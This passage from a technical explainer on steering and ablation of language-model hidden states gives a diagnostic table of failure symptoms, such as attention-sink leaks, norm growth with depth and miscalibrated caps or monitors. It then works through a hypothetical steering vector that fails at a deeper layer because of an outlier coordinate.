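Researchers designed several of the methods described earlier to address specific pitfalls: rotation for normalization, standardizing for outlier dimensions, the cleaned ablation direction for the common mode, and SKOP for shifts in attention.

The safety interventions in the table avoid these pitfalls mostly by accident. Neither Lu and colleagues' main text nor Anthropic's description of its steering method mentions attention sinks. Capping leaves many hidden states unchanged because it is meant to preserve normal behaviour. Averaging over answers excludes the BOS token, but the researchers chose it to capture how the model plays a role. Scaling by the mean norm comes closest to a deliberate correction, since it compensates for differences in norm between layers, but it doesn't protect against sinks.

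Computing the Assistant Axis over answers keeps the BOS token out of the averages, but nobody intended this benefit and it is easy to lose. If someone recomputed the axis over whole conversations, the BOS token would enter the averages, and any difference in length between the two groups would affect the axis.

### A table of checks

The checks below apply both to building an intervention and to judging a published one.

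| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate holds most of the vector's squared length | leak from sinks or punctuation | rebuild the vector without high-norm tokens | drop sinks; match length and punctuation |
| The vector works at one layer and is weak at a later one | longer hidden states, or too few blocks left | compare added length with the median norm at both layers | match relative strength, then compare layers again |
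| Perplexity rises but behaviour doesn't change | too strong a push, or a contaminated vector | add random vectors of equal length | lower the strength if they do equal damage; otherwise rebuild |
| Behaviour changes and answers become garbled | general damage | count broken answers with and without steering | lower the strength; report broken answers separately |
| Ablation garbles ordinary text | ordinary text lies far from zero along the direction | measure its average component | shift the origin or clean the direction |
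| Ablation does very little | zero lies between the groups, or the model compensates | compare group averages; hold the normalization factor fixed | choose a better reference point |
| The model overlooks facts in the prompt | steered queries move attention | compare attention with and without steering | use SKOP or steer fewer tokens |
| Results change with prompt format | a sink at a delimiter or at a second BOS token | plot the norm at each position without steering | fix the format; exempt sinks from large edits |
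| A cap or monitor reacts to ordinary text in a new setting | a threshold from different data | measure ordinary text in that setting | recalibrate |
| Two directions have a high cosine | shared outliers or common mode | shuffle labels; compare with unrelated behaviours | centre raw states; standardize coordinates |

### One failure, step by step

Suppose a vector of length 10 makes a model more candid when added at layer 12. An experimenter rebuilds the vector at layer 24, scales it to the same length and sees no effect. Raising the length to 40 still doesn't change the behaviour, but perplexity rises from 8 to 11.

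The median hidden-state norm explains the first result. It is 50 at layer 12 and 200 at layer 24, so a vector of length 10 turns a typical hidden state by 11 degrees at layer 12 but by only 3 degrees at layer 24. A vector of length 40 produces an 11-degree turn at layer 24 too, so relative strength cannot explain why the behaviour still doesn't change.

Next, the experimenter adds several random vectors of length 40 at layer 24. Perplexity rises only to 8.4, so the extra damage comes from the steering vector's direction. Lowering the strength would reduce the damage without making the vector work. If the random vectors had also raised perplexity to 11, the strength itself would have been the most likely cause.

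One coordinate holds 94 percent of the layer-24 vector's squared length. In an unsteered run, that coordinate has very large values at full stops, and the candid examples contain more full stops than the others. The massive activations in this model keep growing with depth, so little of them had leaked into the vector at layer 12. At layer 24, even after the vector's length was increased to 40, the part outside that coordinate has a length of only about 10. That part turns a typical hidden state by about 3 degrees, no more than the first attempt would have with a clean vector.

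The experimenter rebuilds the vector without the high-norm tokens and adds it again at length 40. If candour now increases and perplexity stays near 8.4, the leak caused the failure. If perplexity falls but the behaviour still doesn't change, there may be too few blocks after layer 24 to act on the edit, and layer 12 is the better choice. In either case, the experimenter has to compare the effect with that of random vectors and test whether the steered model can find facts in a long prompt, because perplexity can miss a loss of that ability.
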